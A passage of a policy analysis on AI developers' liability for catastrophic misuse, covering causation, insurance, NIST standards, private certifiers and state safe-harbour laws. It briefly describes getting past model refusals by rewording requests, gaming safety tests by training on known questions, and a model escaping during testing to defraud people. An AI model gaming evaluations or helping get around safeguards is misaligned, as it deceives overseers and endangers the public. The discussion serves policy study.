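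Even a developer that loses in court may not have to pay all the damages. Some states make each wrongdoer pay only for its own share of the fault. If a jury in such a state assigned 90% of the fault to the attacker, the families in the pathogen case would collect $60 million of their $600 million from the developer. Other states make a company pay in full if its carelessness let an intentional crime happen.

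### Proof that the model made a difference

OpenAI publicly responded to the Florida State University suits by saying that ChatGPT had given factual responses based on broadly available information, according to AI Law Wiki's *News May 12 2026* (2026). This is partly an argument about causation. If the gunman could have learned the same things from a search engine, the shooting might have happened without ChatGPT. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that negligence claims over such violence will probably depend on causation.

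The plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness more likely than not made the difference. Let *a* be the attacker's chance of success with the model's help and *b* the chance without it. If the help never makes an attack less likely to succeed, the probability that a successful attack needed it is

(*a* − *b*) / *a*.

This is more than one half only if *a* is more than twice *b*. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 30% to 50%. The probability that a successful attack needed the model is then 40%, and the victims lose. If the model raises the chance from 10% to 50%, the probability is 80%, and they win.

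This all-or-nothing rule makes liability a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. If a model raised every attacker's chance of success from 30% to 50%, two in five successful attacks would have failed without it, but its developer would pay for none of them. If the model raised the chance from 10% to 50%, the developer would pay for every successful attack, including the one in five that would have succeeded anyway.

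Juries usually have evidence about the specific case as well as averages. The chat records might show that the attacker had failed at one step for months and succeeded the day after the model explained it. The attacker in the pathogen case had some laboratory training, though, and the developer would argue that he could have succeeded without the model. Experiments that compare what people can do with and without a model can directly estimate *a* and *b*. If a government standard required these experiments, the developers who adopted it would produce some of the best evidence on causation, whether it helped or hurt them in court.

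A developer can also argue that better safeguards on its model wouldn't have prevented the harm, because the attacker would have used another model. This may be true if a rival's chatbot had equally weak safeguards or an equally capable model was free to download. If the whole industry is careless, every company can make this argument. Courts have occasionally relaxed the rules on causation to stop several careless defendants from escaping liability in this way, but victims couldn't count on it. The defence gets stronger as downloadable models improve.

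The evidence may also be in another country. OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the Tumbler Ridge suits, partly because much of the evidence on causation is in British Columbia, where a California court can't compel witnesses to testify (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). Victims of a pandemic that began abroad would face the same difficulty.

### Models altered after release

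Suppose a developer gives a model's weights to a university, which carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. He compares the developer to a company that makes sound parts for somebody else's defective product. California's Supreme Court refused in 2012 to hold such a company liable, partly because it doubted that manufacturers could insure against the dangers of every product that might contain their parts.

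A developer that posts its weights online makes them available to anyone, trustworthy or not. Ramakrishnan adds that the most effective ways to elicit a model's dangerous abilities may emerge only after release, when the developer can no longer respond. By contrast, a developer that lets customers retrain a model on its own servers can look for suspicious requests and cut off access.

The victims' case would therefore depend on the decision to release the weights. The judge in *Garcia* found a duty because the company was in a position to control the risk. A developer loses that control once it releases the weights, but a court could look at the time before the release and still find the developer careless. The court would then have to weigh the benefits of release, which Ramakrishnan takes seriously. For example, outside researchers can study how a model works only if they have its weights.

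The victims would also have to separate the developer's contribution to the harm from everyone else's. If an attacker had retrained the model on virology papers, a jury might decide that the papers, rather than the original model, made the attack possible. For these reasons, developers of downloadable models probably face less liability than developers that keep their weights private, even though they have less control over misuse, and a safe harbour would therefore offer them less.

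Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, thieves or foreign governments could steal them. The developer might be liable if its security was poor, but victims would have to trace the attack to a stolen copy.

### More damage than a company can pay

A company is judgment-proof to the extent that it can't pay the damages a court awards. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year. But if the developer could pay at most $500 billion, its expected liability is at most $500 million a year.

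That assumes the victims always win. If they had a 70% chance of overcoming each of four independent obstacles, they would win about a quarter of the time. If they won one time in five, the developer's expected liability would fall to $100 million a year, or 2% of the expected damage. The table repeats the calculation for companies of different sizes.

| Most the developer could pay | Expected liability if victims always win | Expected liability if they win one time in five | Share of expected damage |
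|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 million | $1 million | 0.02% |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $10 million | 0.2% |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $100 million | 2% |
| $2 trillion | $2 billion | $400 million | 8% |

A company's market value is mostly a forecast of its profits, and it would collapse if the company had just helped to cause a pandemic. Investors who bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 valued the company at $500 billion, and the leading developers' valuations have risen since. Much of the industry's money has gone into chips and data centres, and lenders may have first claim on those. The $50 billion row may therefore be more realistic for a company that does only AI, even one valued at ten times as much. Google's parent, Alphabet, could pay more because it earns large profits from advertising.

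Suppose a monitoring system couldn't prevent an attack but would alert health officials early enough to cut the damage from $5 trillion to $1 trillion. The system would save society $4 billion a year on average, but it wouldn't reduce what the $500 billion developer would pay in damages, because the developer would go bankrupt either way.

Limited liability protects the developer's shareholders. If the company can't pay its debts, creditors and victims can take what it owns but generally can't pursue its shareholders. An investor who put $10 million into the developer loses at most $10 million, whether the catastrophe costs $500 billion or $5 trillion, but can make many times that if the company succeeds. This rule lets people invest in companies they don't manage, but it also gives them less reason to ask whether the managers are risking a catastrophe.

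Limited liability doesn't protect managers from claims over their own wrongdoing. Florida is trying to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls his "utter disregard for the risk to human life" (National Law Review, *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability*, 2026). A personal lawsuit might well frighten an executive, but no executive could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Weil's proposed punitive damages for near misses are meant to make the company pay before a catastrophe, while it still can.

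On these figures, a safe harbour can give developers enough reason to take cheap precautions but not expensive ones. Suppose a government standard would cut the yearly chance of the $5 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.06%, preventing $2 billion of expected damage a year. A developer with $100 million of expected liability would save $40 million by adopting the standard without a safe harbour and $100 million by adopting it with full protection. If the standard consisted of tests and filters costing $50 million a year, the developer would have a financial reason to adopt it only with the safe harbour.

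But if the standard required security good enough to stop foreign spies, or long delays before each release, it might cost $500 million. The developer would then turn it down, even though it would prevent four times as much damage as it cost. A developer that could pay only $50 billion would find even the $50 million standard too expensive, since adoption with full protection would be worth just $10 million to it.

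### Why boards and insurers may still care

Expected liability of $100 million a year represents a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of losing everything in court, rather than a routine expense, and the real chance could be ten times higher or lower. A cautious board might pay more than $100 million to remove that risk. It might also value a safe harbour that ended lawsuits early, because defending a lawsuit costs money even when the company wins.

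A developer whose model had helped to kill a million people would probably not survive, even with immunity from lawsuits. Customers would leave, and governments would probably shut it down. Directors who fear the company's collapse already have a strong reason to prevent such misuse, and immunity would remove only part of that reason.

Insurers have responded to the uncertainty before courts have resolved it. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (Ryan, Vance and Boley, January 2026) advised underwriters to consider adding AI-specific terms to their policies. It cited a series of state bills that would create new rights to sue, including a Michigan bill that would let children and their guardians claim damages over chatbots capable of encouraging self-harm or violence.

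Some insurers already had such terms available. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for much of the American insurance industry, issued optional exclusions that took effect the same month. These let insurers exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI from a business's general liability policy. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI.

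Businesses can buy some specialised cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy suits a company whose chatbot gives customers wrong answers but not a developer worried about terrorism. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. The full $300 million would pay half of the families' losses in the pathogen case, and less than a hundredth of 1% of the losses in a $5 trillion catastrophe.

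Catastrophic misuse is hard to insure, partly because insurers use past claims to set prices and there are none for this kind of harm. One flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims in the same week. A government standard could help, even without a safe harbour, by giving underwriters something definite to inspect.

### Smaller disasters and compulsory insurance

Developers have more reason to accept the trade for harms they could pay for. A company that can raise $500 billion could easily pay for the $10 billion catastrophe in the earlier examples. If victims win one time in five, that company expects to pay 20 cents for each dollar of damage, compared with 2 cents for the $5 trillion catastrophe. Large frauds and ransomware attacks are probably also more common than pandemics, so managers and insurers can estimate their risk better.

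Victims also give up more when harms are mid-sized. Full protection costs them only 2% of their expected losses in the $5 trillion case, but in the $10 billion case it takes away compensation they had a real chance of collecting. A safe harbour for mid-sized harms is therefore more likely to attract developers, but a legislature has more reason to insist on a strict standard in return.

Even here, a safe harbour can give small developers too little incentive to adopt a standard. Suppose a company could pay only $1 billion and has a 1% yearly chance of contributing to the $10 billion catastrophe. If victims win one time in five, its expected liability is $2 million a year, so even full protection would save it too little to justify adopting a standard that costs $15 million.

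A legislature could change this by requiring the developer to carry $10 billion of liability insurance. The insurer would expect to pay out $20 million a year and would have to charge at least that much. Adopting the standard, which cuts the risk to 0.6%, would lower the expected payout to $12 million. If the insurer passed on the difference, the developer would save $8 million a year without any safe harbour. If a safe harbour gave full protection, a developer that adopted the standard would need almost no insurance against this risk and would save about $20 million, enough to cover the cost of the standard.

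Compulsory insurance would make the safe harbour ten times as valuable to this developer. But full protection would also remove the main advantage of having an insurer. An insurer that might have to pay $10 billion has a strong reason to ask whether managers have ignored an engineer's memo, but it loses that reason once the developer is immune.

A better combination would keep adopters liable up to the insured amount and protect them only above it. Congress chose a version of this for nuclear power. The insurer would keep inspecting the developer, and victims could count on a fund. For the $5 trillion catastrophe, however, a $10 billion limit would cut the $500 billion developer's expected payments from $100 million a year to $2 million. If the legislature let victims collect the insurance without proving carelessness or causation, expected payments would rise to $10 million a year. Victims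 would still get less on average than under ordinary liability, but without years of litigation.

Nobody has shown that insurers would sell $10 billion of this cover. That amount is more than 30 times the cover OpenAI reportedly obtained in 2025, so the government might have to provide some of it. Like a bankrupt developer, an insurer that owes at most $10 billion also has no financial reason to care whether a catastrophe costs $10 billion or $5 trillion.

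## Whether a standard can stand in for reasonable care, and who should write it

In the worked examples, following the standard cost $15 million a year and cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.6%. No real AI standard has figures like these. NIST has published long lists of sensible practices, but nobody has measured how much they reduce risk, so a law that treated following them as reasonable care would rest partly on the assumption that they work.

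### What NIST has published

The AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers a company's policies and who is responsible for them. *Map* means working out how people will use a system and whom it might hurt. *Measure* means testing for those risks, and *manage* means deciding what to do about them, including whether to go ahead with the system. NIST breaks the functions down into 72 outcomes. A company can meet many of them by having a policy, or by evaluating something and documenting the result. The same text covers both a bank's loan software and a frontier model, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

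NIST has added to the framework since 2023, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. In July 2024 it released a profile for generative AI. The profile covers 12 risks, including easier access to information about biological and chemical weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for another profile, on AI in critical infrastructure.

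NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is out of date, and NIST was still revising it in August 2026. One reason, mentioned in the notice above the framework, is that the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those deletions relates to weapons or hacking.

NIST addresses catastrophic misuse in a different document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1. Its seven objectives for developers are to identify how people might misuse a planned model, plan for those risks, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards and disclose what they have done. Appendices apply these objectives to chemical and biological weapons and to hacking.

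AI 800-1 is only a draft. NIST issued the second version in January 2025, partly under an executive order that President Trump revoked days later. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records no step after the comment period closed that March, and NIST does not appear to have finished the guidance.

CAISI's newer work has a different focus. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, gives CAISI five priorities. They include spreading American AI through the economy, tracking competition with China and secure deployment, but the list doesn't mention misuse by criminals. In February CAISI began an initiative on standards for AI agents, according to the online guide *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2026). NIST is also drafting a cybersecurity profile for AI and a set of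 security controls for AI systems, which Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes. The controls adapt an existing NIST catalogue, so they may be easier to check than the framework.

A legislature that wanted to offer a safe harbour from liability for catastrophic misuse today would have to use either a general framework that NIST is rewriting or a draft that NIST seems to have set aside. Otherwise, it would have to wait for CAISI to write something new, as Hopkins et al. propose CAISI should do for biology.

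### Checking one practice

Testing safeguards with a red team, a group that attacks a model as a criminal would, is the practice in AI 800-1 that best fits the pathogen case. NIST recommends giving the team a clear task, a measure of success and at least as much information as an attacker would have. Its members should be independent of the developer and have no reason to go easy on it. The developer can then document the team's goal, expertise, time and access, and summarise how far it got.

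With this record and interviews with the team, an examiner could confirm that the test took place and that the team had, say, three biologists and six weeks, but it would be harder to decide whether that was enough. NIST wants developers to compare the team's resources with those of a relevant attacker, but a private examiner may have little idea what a terrorist group can do. Many of the recommendations also begin with "consider", and it is very hard to prove that a company failed to consider something. A developer can also substitute its own practice if it explains why that practice works just as well.

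The bigger problem for a safe harbour is that the red-teaming practice has no pass mark. If the red team gets past the safeguards every day for six weeks, a developer that records this accurately has still done what the practice recommends. Under the next objective, the developer should add safeguards "proportionate to the model's misuse risk", but that wording is so loose that a jury would still have to decide whether the developer was negligent in the ordinary sense.

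NIST acknowledges these limits. It calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and says that few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate in real conditions. It also warns that a model trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply if someone rewords them, which is how the attacker in the pathogen case got help. A developer that ignored this warning might still be able to show that it followed the draft.

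The examiner would learn more by attacking the model itself. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt independently has a chance *f* of success, the probability of 1,000 failures in a row is

(1 − *f*)^1000.

This is 5% when *f* is about 0.3%, so the examiner can be fairly confident that the safeguards fail less often than that. But a criminal who made 1,000 attempts against safeguards that failed 0.3% of the time would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. To cut that chance to 5%, *f* would have to be about 0.005%, and the examiner would need roughly 58,000 attempts without a success to confirm it. Automated attacks could supply that many, but a real attacker learns from each failure and tries something new, so even this result would overstate how safe the model was.

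All of this requires access that outsiders usually lack. Kierans and colleagues propose that developers keep safety documentation, modelled partly on practice in nuclear energy and aviation software, so that others can verify the developers' claims.

### Process and performance

A process standard specifies what a company must do, and a performance standard specifies the result it must achieve. A building code can require an engineer to review the plans, or it can require that a wall withstand fire for two hours. The NIST framework and AI 800-1 are process standards. A performance standard for the pathogen case might require that five biologists, given 200 hours with the model, fail to get working answers to any of 50 questions the developer has never seen.

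Ball complains that many AI laws add paperwork without defining what responsible use of AI looks like in a particular setting. He wants regulators to write "quantitative, objective standards" instead. The problem is more serious with a safe harbour because, in the earlier example, full protection was worth $20 million a year to a developer however little the standard reduced the risk. Suppose a process standard costs $2 million a year to document and leaves the risk at 1%. The developer gains $18 million a year by adopting it, while victims lose $20 million a year in expected compensation without any reduction in risk.

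Process standards require a company to look for risks, and it will probably find some. The records also help victims and regulators later. Such standards suit AI, where nobody yet knows what results to require, and they go out of date more slowly than tests do.

A developer can meet a performance standard by training its model to refuse the questions in a test it has seen, without making the model any safer. The examiner therefore has to keep the questions secret and replace them often. NIST adds that test results may not carry over to the real world. A model may appear dangerous in a cheap test but not in a more realistic one, and most attacks also need materials, equipment and skills that a test of the model leaves out.

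No one can directly measure whether a standard reduces the risk of catastrophe, which is the result that matters most. Suppose five frontier developers each have a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is about 39%. If they all adopt a standard that cuts the yearly risk to 0.6%, the ten-year chance falls to about 26%. A regulator would learn almost nothing about whether the standard worked from ten years without a catastrophe. Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge certifiers by the number of harmful incidents at the companies they oversee. That could work for fraud, which is common, but mass-casualty attacks are too rare, so everyone has to rely on tests that only approximate the danger.

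A legislature can give different standards different legal weight. Following a process standard could count as evidence of care, or at most create a presumption of care that evidence such as an engineer's memo could overturn. It would make sense to reserve a full defence for developers that had passed a hard test run by an outside party.

### Old standards and new models

NIST published its framework two months after the release of ChatGPT, and in the four years since, models have changed far more than the framework has. A single model can also change a great deal within a year. Ball noted in 2025 that developers were updating their models' weights almost every week. A certificate for one version would soon describe a model no longer in use.

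Ball would therefore certify the company, including its research practices and internal models, and have an examiner audit it once a year. This avoids constant recertification, but a company that passed in January could release a much more capable model in March, which would be protected for ten months before the next audit. A better rule might require a new examination whenever the developer's own tests showed that a dangerous ability had increased by a set amount. Another option comes from American medical device law, which since 2022 has let manufacturers get advance approval for a plan of future changes and requires a new review only for changes outside the plan.

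The statute must also specify which version of the standard counts. Suppose the developer in the pathogen case released its model in January, CAISI added a test for disguised requests in June, and the attack came in September. If the version in force at release applies, the developer keeps its protection without ever running the new test. If the version in force at the time of the attack applies, the developer has to meet the updated standard, perhaps after a grace period of a few months. Requiring updates seems fair for a model on the developer's own servers. But a developer that published its weights in January can't fix the copies in June, so it would lose its protection without having done anything new, although it would know about this risk before deciding to publish.

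Officials may also stop updating the standard altogether, as they did with DNA screening. The law could then let companies keep using obsolete tests to shield themselves from liability, or it could end the protection after a set period. If the protection ended, adopters would return to ordinary negligence law, where having followed the old standard still counts as evidence of care. That would limit the apparent unfairness of making them suffer for the government's delay. They would also have a strong reason to press officials for a new standard.

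### When official approval defeats a claim

As a rule, compliance is only evidence of care. The best-known exception concerns certain medical devices, and it shows how much official scrutiny American law has expected before giving a manufacturer nearly complete protection.

In 1996 a doctor treating Charles Riegel inflated a balloon catheter in his artery beyond the pressure on its label, and it burst. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, over the catheter's design and label. The US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against them in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A 1976 federal statute bars states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them, and the Court held that a jury's finding of negligence would be such a requirement.

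The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had put the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding review. The FDA spends an average of about 1,200 hours on each such application, according to the figures the Court used. It examines the design, manufacturing methods and label, weighs the likely benefits against the risks, and can refuse approval. After approval, the manufacturer must get permission for any change that affects safety and must report injuries. The FDA can also withdraw its approval.

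Most devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an older one. That review took an average of 20 hours. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a failed pacemaker, the Court let the patient's claims go ahead, largely because the FDA had checked the pacemaker for similarity, not safety.

Even under the stronger protection, a patient can sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements and state law also makes that conduct wrongful. Medicines get less protection, though the FDA reviews them just as closely. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who had lost her arm after an injection kept a jury award of $6.7 million because Congress had passed no comparable clause for medicines and the company could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA. Michigan gave drug companies a near-complete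 defence for FDA-approved medicines in the 1990s but repealed it in 2023.

A developer that follows a NIST framework is in a weaker position than even the pacemaker's manufacturer. No official has examined its model, nobody can block the model's sale, and the developer is free to change it after release. Because the framework is voluntary, it also imposes no federal requirement that could displace state law. A legislature can still create a defence by statute, but it can't rely on the reasoning in *Riegel* to justify one. The closest AI equivalent would be approval under the MONITOR Act. The comparison with the catheter would hold only if the Act's reviewers examined the particular model's safeguards in depth, and did so again after major changes.

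The device cases also show the drawback of a full defence. If the FDA misses a defect in 1,200 hours of review, an injured patient may have no claim against anyone except perhaps the doctor. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the lone dissenter in *Riegel*, did not believe that Congress had meant to take away patients' long-standing right to sue.

### Competing private certifiers

Ball doesn't want officials to do the reviewing, or even to write the standards. He thinks a single government regulator would be slow to adopt new technology and short of money. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and other groups that AI threatens could also lobby it to hold the technology back. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark had already proposed "regulatory markets", in which companies must buy oversight from private regulators that government licenses. Ball's version, which draws heavily on theirs, is voluntary and works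 like this:

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body writes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants protection picks a body, proves that it meets the body's standards and receives a certificate. The body audits it once a year.
4. The certificate protects the developer from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
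5. If the developer stops complying, the body can take the protection away.
6. The commission audits the bodies and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for instance by ignoring violations.

The commission would include outside experts and officials such as the director of NIST. It would have no general power to make rules, so that politicians couldn't use it for other purposes. Ball hopes competition between bodies would keep costs down and encourage experiments, such as using AI to monitor developers continuously. One body might specialise in models with downloadable weights.

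Because Ball thinks AI resembles electricity or the telephone network, the protection covers only misuse by others. A developer would still be liable if its own model escaped during testing and defrauded people, and consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply. In his newsletter essay *Putting Private Governance into Action*, he stresses that a developer can leave the scheme at any time and return to ordinary liability, which makes the offer "all upside" for the developer.

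Under Ball's scheme, the families in the pathogen case would have to prove gross negligence or recklessness. The engineer's memo might well be enough, but without it they would almost certainly lose. The scheme is therefore better for victims than a checklist that defeats every claim, but much worse for them than the presumption that California's Senator McNerney accepted in his amended bill.

Ball is open to weaker versions. The immunity could shrink to a rebuttable presumption or disappear above $500 million of property damage or some number of deaths. He also suggests that a presumption could replace the immunity altogether, though some developers might then decline to take part. The threshold oddly restores liability for catastrophic misuse, which developers are least able to pay for, while protecting them in the smaller cases where lawsuits work best.

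### A race to the bottom

If developers can choose their certifier, they may choose the most lenient. In The Cognitive Revolution's episode *Private Governance*, the hosts raised this concern with Hadfield and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the organisation that turned Ball's idea into model legislation. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to developers paying certifiers as well as choosing them, because a certifier that depends on developers' fees has a financial reason to keep them happy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

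Ball anticipates this objection. If a certifying body's carelessness lets one developer cause a major harm, the commission can revoke the body's licence, and every developer it certified then loses its protection. Developers therefore have reason to avoid certifiers known to be lax, and to watch who else uses their own.

The threat of losing its licence may be too weak to stop a lax certification body from attracting developers. In the earlier example, a developer that met the standard still faced $12 million a year in liability, so a year of full protection is worth $12 million to it. Suppose a lax body saves the developer $5 million a year compared with a strict one, but has a 10% chance each year of losing its licence, after which its customers need a year to get certified elsewhere. The developer expects to lose $1.2 million a year from revocation, so it still chooses the lax body. The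 yearly chance of revocation would have to exceed about 42% for the developer to choose the strict one.

Certifiers would also have very few customers. If Khan is right that there are roughly five frontier developers, a certifier might have two or three of them, and one unhappy developer could leave and take a third of its income. Revoking that certifier's licence could strip protection from half the industry. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument that the commission should use only for serious misconduct, and a commission might hesitate to use it even then.

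Ball doesn't specify whether revocation would apply to the disaster that prompted it. If it took effect only afterwards, the victims of that disaster would recover nothing. If it also applied to their claims, a certificate from a lax body wouldn't protect the developer against them, which would give developers a reason to choose a strict one. But developers then couldn't rely on a certificate until they knew how the commission would judge the certifier, and they would lose much of the certainty the safe harbour was meant to provide.

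Taking the choice of certifier away from developers would deal with the problem more directly. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported that dirty plants met the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. A model's safeguards are harder to measure than smoke, but the conflict of interest is the same. Anthropic's proposal to assign the best evaluators at random would remove part of that conflict.

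As further safeguards, Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background. Those limits could be hard to meet when so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his paper. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Fathom sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier under it.

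In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht supports Ball's general approach but worries that government's own ability to oversee AI could weaken if private bodies did the work. Officials would then struggle to tell whether a certifier was any good. He also doubts that the scheme would last once AI development became a national security matter, because developers might win exemptions from it. The classified benchmark for hacking that President Trump ordered in June 2026 suggests that AI development is already becoming such a matter.

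### Who should write the standard

In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom now describes a different division of labour, in which government sets standards for the outcomes it wants and licensed bodies check whether AI systems meet them. Connecticut is trying something similar in a pilot programme. This approach would give elected officials a say in how much risk is acceptable, which neither NIST's framework nor Ball's certifiers would do. But an outcome such as "no meaningful help with biological weapons" still needs a test, and if the licensed bodies write the tests, they decide how demanding the standard is.

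Mueller and Yoo (*Private Standards-Based Approach to AI Governance*, 2026) propose relying on voluntary standards that companies, researchers and other interested groups agree on in an open process. They cite the success of such standards in earlier digital technologies, and call the approach "second-best" because practical constraints rule out an ideal one. Consensus has worked well where every company wanted the same thing, such as networks that could connect to one another, but developers have less reason to agree on a safety test that some of their own models would fail.

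Industry also influences standards that government writes. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI development, commented on the first draft of AI 800-1 and says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second. This is proper, since agencies publish drafts to get comments, and developers often know more than the officials. But NIST was writing voluntary advice. If following the same text removed $12 million a year of a developer's liability, changing "should" to "consider" in an important sentence would be worth a great deal of money, and companies would try harder to influence the wording.

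For catastrophic misuse, the best arrangement is probably the one closest to the Johns Hopkins proposal, in which CAISI writes the tests after public comment and private examiners run them. The government has the intelligence about attackers, and a single set of tests leaves examiners less to compete over. For this to work, someone other than the developer should choose the examiner, and CAISI would need enough staff to replace the tests before developers learned to pass them without making their models safer.

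Whoever writes the standard will sometimes get it wrong, and somebody then has to bear the loss. *Damned for Their Judgment* (Heidt, 2010) describes the National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association that developed minimum standards for swimming pools by surveying its members and did not check whether builders followed them. In 2000 an appeals court in Washington state upheld a verdict against the institute after a dive into a backyard pool left a teenager paralysed. Such liability gives private bodies a reason to write standards carefully, but it may also deter good ones from writing them.

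Federal agencies are generally immune from claims over policy judgements of this kind. If CAISI left an obvious attack out of its tests and Congress had given adopters full protection, the families in the pathogen case could sue only the attacker, who has no money. They could perhaps sue a private certifier, but it would be far poorer than the developer it certified. The law review article *Private Regulation* would give those who follow private regulators' guidelines a defence in court, and also proposes a way to guarantee that the regulators stay solvent. A legislature that copied the defence without the guarantee would leave victims with a right to sue a body that couldn't pay them.

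## Whether earlier safe harbours changed what companies did

American legislatures have limited companies' liability for hazardous activities since at least 1957, and several of the laws required precautions in return. The closest precedent for the AI proposals is an Ohio data breach law, in effect since November 2018, which protects companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as the one NIST publishes. No published study appears to have measured whether the law led companies to adopt a framework or made data safer.

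### What Ohio offered

The law is a chapter of the Ohio Revised Code called *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*. It gives a business an affirmative defence when hackers steal personal information from it. The business must prove that it had and followed a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a framework on the state's list. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, two more detailed sets of NIST controls, the federal government's rules for cloud services and a family of ISO standards. Hospitals and banks can rely on the federal security rules that already bind them. When a framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

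The defence covers tort claims that poor security led to a breach. It doesn't cover contract claims, and BakerHostetler's *Ohio Law Offers Safe Harbor to Companies Meeting Cyber Standards* points out that it doesn't apply to tort claims that plaintiffs bring in another state under another state's law. Most large breaches affect people in several states, so plaintiffs can often sue elsewhere.

Even inside Ohio, it is hard to say how much protection the defence gives. A programme has to suit the business's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools, so a jury would be applying something like the ordinary negligence standard. NIST doesn't certify companies against its framework, so a business can't settle the question with an official certificate. The Akron Legal News noted that the statute never explains what effect the defence would have at trial, and the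 bill's sponsor, Kevin Bacon, agreed that it wasn't really a safe harbour. He was probably understating its effect, since an affirmative defence normally defeats a claim. But a company deciding in 2018 whether to spend money on a framework would have had good reason to doubt how much the defence would help.

### What other states copied

Five more states have passed broadly similar laws, which Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) compares with Ohio's.

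| State and year | What the company gets | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Defence to tort claims | Follow a listed framework |
| Utah, 2021 | Similar defence | Follow a listed framework or a reasonable programme of its own |
| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages | Follow a listed framework and avoid gross negligence |
| Iowa, 2023 | Similar defence | Follow a listed framework and spend at least as much as its probable loss from a breach |
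| Tennessee, 2024 | No liability in class actions without gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Nothing |
| Texas, 2025 | No punitive damages, if it has fewer than 250 employees | Run a security programme suited to its size |

Utah denies the defence to a company that had actual notice of a threat and didn't try to fix the problem. Under a similar rule, the developer in the pathogen case would lose its defence because of the engineer's memo.

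Iowa's safe harbour requires too much spending. By Quinn Emanuel's reading, a company that expects $5 million in probable losses has to spend at least about $5 million a year on security, which is likely to deter most companies. The requirement also makes poor economic sense, because security spending reduces the chance of a breach but never eliminates it. In the standard model of the problem, by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, a company should usually spend no more than about 37% of its expected loss.

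Tennessee's law protects companies whether or not they do anything about security. The governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed safe harbour bills in 2024. Ron DeSantis of Florida objected that his state's bill would encourage companies to do the minimum, the same complaint the California committee made about SB 813.

People who follow these laws disagree about which states have one. A paper from RIMS, a society of risk managers, also counts six, but its list includes Oregon and leaves out Texas, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025).

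### Seven years of the Ohio defence

According to Quinn Emanuel, Ohio's legislature expected the law to deter some lawsuits and help courts resolve cases faster. There is little sign of either in court records. One legal database lists only two decisions related to the *Safe harbor requirements* section of the Ohio Revised Code, both from 2025, and neither was won by a company that had followed a framework.

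In one of them, *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (Court of Claims of Ohio, 2025), the plaintiffs relied on the statute. Hackers had broken into the state lottery's systems, and players argued that if the law offered a defence to companies with reasonable security, there must be a duty to have it. The judge rejected this because the statute provides that it creates no right to sue. He dismissed the tort claims for lack of jurisdiction because the defendant was a state agency, and he did not have to decide whether the lottery's security conformed to any standard.

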